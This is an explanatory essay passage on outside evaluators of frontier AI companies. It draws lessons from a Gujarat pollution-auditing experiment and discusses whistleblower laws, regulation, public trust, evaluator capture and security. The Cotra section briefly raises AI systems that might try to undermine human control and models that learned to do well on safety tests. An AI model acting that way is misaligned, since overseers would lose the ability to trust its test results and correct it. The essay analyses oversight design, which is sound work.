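Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory picked its auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories. About half the factories kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to repeat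 some of the measurements (back-checks). In the second year, they paid auditors more for readings that agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Consider 100 such plants. Even if all seven of the reported violators were guilty, 52 of the 93 plants with a clean report were violating the limit too:

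52/93 ≈ 56%

Someone who knew only that a plant was in this group should have put the chance of a violation at 59%, and a clean audit should have lowered that estimate only to 56%. The audits were nearly useless as evidence, although each looked like an independent measurement.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. That figure covers several pollutants, but if it applied to the 52 false reports above, about 10 would remain. A plant with a clean report would then have roughly a 20% chance of being in violation. The plants responded by cutting their emissions an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

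The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The AI arrangements include few of these changes anyway. Evaluators aren't assigned at random, there is no central fund, and OpenAI even approves individual members of Transluce's team. METR and Transluce avoid the conflict of interest that fees create by refusing the companies' money, but they still depend on the companies for access. An evaluator that exists to study the most capable models has a lot to lose if a company shuts it out.

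In a proper back-check, a second team, chosen by someone else, repeats part of the first team's work without knowing its results. Such checks are missing too, although METR and Apollo will both look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's training, and a large disagreement between them would be informative. Brundage and colleagues include several independently selected teams only at their fourth level.

AI evaluators' findings can also be harder to check than those of Gujarat's auditors. Engineers can sample the same chimney twice, but no instrument can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Back-checks would work best on plain factual questions, such as whether a company's monitoring covered a particular training run.

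### Employees as a source of evidence

Evaluators learn much of what matters by talking to staff, but OpenAI doesn't let Apollo publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and half-understood remarks, but if an employee told Apollo about an unlogged test run, Apollo might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

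Employees can report concerns outside the company themselves, at some risk. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

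That law would do little to protect an engineer who knew that a benchmark score was misleading, since a misleading score is rarely a catastrophic danger. It would not protect a casting assistant who had heard someone ask for a voice like Johansson's. Other laws protect employees who report crimes or securities fraud, and the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. None of these laws gives employees a general right to tell the public that their company has been dishonest.

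Dismissals can be hard to interpret. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. A company might dismiss a researcher for mishandling confidential material, or it might use a confidentiality rule to get rid of a critic. Sometimes the same act is both a breach of confidentiality and a criticism, as when an employee shares a secret document because it shows a danger. A safety researcher's dismissal is therefore weak evidence of what they knew. More useful evidence would include the dates of any complaints the researcher had made, the exact rule the company applied, and whether it had dismissed others who broke the same rule but had not criticised the company.

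If employees believe a colleague was fired for speaking up, they will be more careful about what they tell evaluators, whatever the real reason for the dismissal. Their silence is then weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, as was the silence of former employees bound by OpenAI's old exit agreements.

### What the law requires

No law in California or New York forced Anthropic or OpenAI to give evaluators access. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none would have to say so, which creates some pressure to use them, but the act doesn't require an audit.

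New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports. It doesn't require companies to hire an auditor.

The European Union goes furthest, with an AI Act that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent external evaluations but makes exceptions, including for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. A company could plausibly use that exception, because Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluation organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most capable AI. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed the code at that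 time.

In the United States, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Breaking this kind of pledge could hurt a company's reputation, but the company still decides which evaluators to admit and what to show them.

### Whether outside checks raise public trust

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, about seven in ten Americans said independent experts should test AI systems for safety. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of 17 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, found that 75% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurances such as independent review or certification.

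In answers like these, people are predicting their own reactions, and hardly anyone would tell a pollster that an independent check would make them less trusting. Respondents can also imagine an ideal check, done by someone they respect and with a clear result. A real one might come from an organisation they have never heard of, in a long report with passages blacked out.

Experiments with labels come closer to measuring a change in trust. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues, in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 more about AI systems with and without a certification label. The label raised trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy better than doubts about how well the system worked. But participants judged systems that were described to them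 and that they had no history with. Someone who already thinks OpenAI lied about a film star's voice might suspect the company had bought the label.

No embedded evaluator has the power to stop an AI company from training or releasing a model, and that kind of power impressed the students in Slovic's nuclear study. However, a university committee's verdict was enough to restore the accused psychologist's reputation, so a clear answer to a specific charge may help a company's reputation more than general oversight. METR's estimates, with their wide ranges and missing evidence, are more honest than a simple verdict, but they probably reassure fewer people.

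Nobody appears to have measured whether METR's arrival at Anthropic changed what people think of the company. A good study would show one group a real METR report, tell a second group only that evaluators were present, and tell a third nothing. It would then ask participants to do something that requires trust, such as sharing personal data, and question them again weeks later.

More trust isn't always good. Benjamin Edelman, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), found that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known privacy seal, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites it certified, and bad sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. An AI company with something to hide could have the same reason to invite a friendly or badly equipped evaluator.

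### Capture, security and unsettled science

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with similar ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The essay also objected that METR was short of staff and that Anthropic could revoke its authority at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

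The objection about authority is the strongest of these, and only a law or a binding long-term contract would answer it. The objection about social ties is also fair, but it is hard to act on while so few people have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company, require everyone else to disclose theirs, and set waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Many of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and they deserve credit for proposing rules that would restrict themselves.

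Evaluators' conduct is also evidence about whether the companies have captured them. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic, and Apollo criticised OpenAI's terms while its pilot was under way. Outside reviews have found gaps in a company's safety practices that the company then closed. A captured evaluator could do some of this for show, but it would have little reason to keep telling readers how limited its access was.

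In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks outside verification is valuable but worries that the industry is adopting it too soon, because companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned in training to do well on the tests. An evaluator who reads secret evidence and announces that the risk is low is therefore only offering an expert opinion. Cotra would rather have companies publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards.

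Her objection applies less to narrower questions. An evaluator doesn't need a mature science of risk to find out whether a company ran a benchmark before a certain date, or whether the model it tested is the one it sells. The public also has the least reason to accept a company's word on these questions. Evaluators could answer more of them if companies extended their agreements beyond safety.

Companies reasonably worry about security, because each outsider with access is another person a thief could target, and evaluators are small organisations. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it called both incidents near misses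 and spent more on security afterwards.

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work on company premises and devices, which keeps most of the secrets inside the company. But a company can, in principle, see what evaluators search for on its machines. If they start looking through the logs of one training run, the staff responsible may find out before the evaluators ask any questions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have a secure environment that the company can't observe, which would require the company to trust the evaluators in turn.
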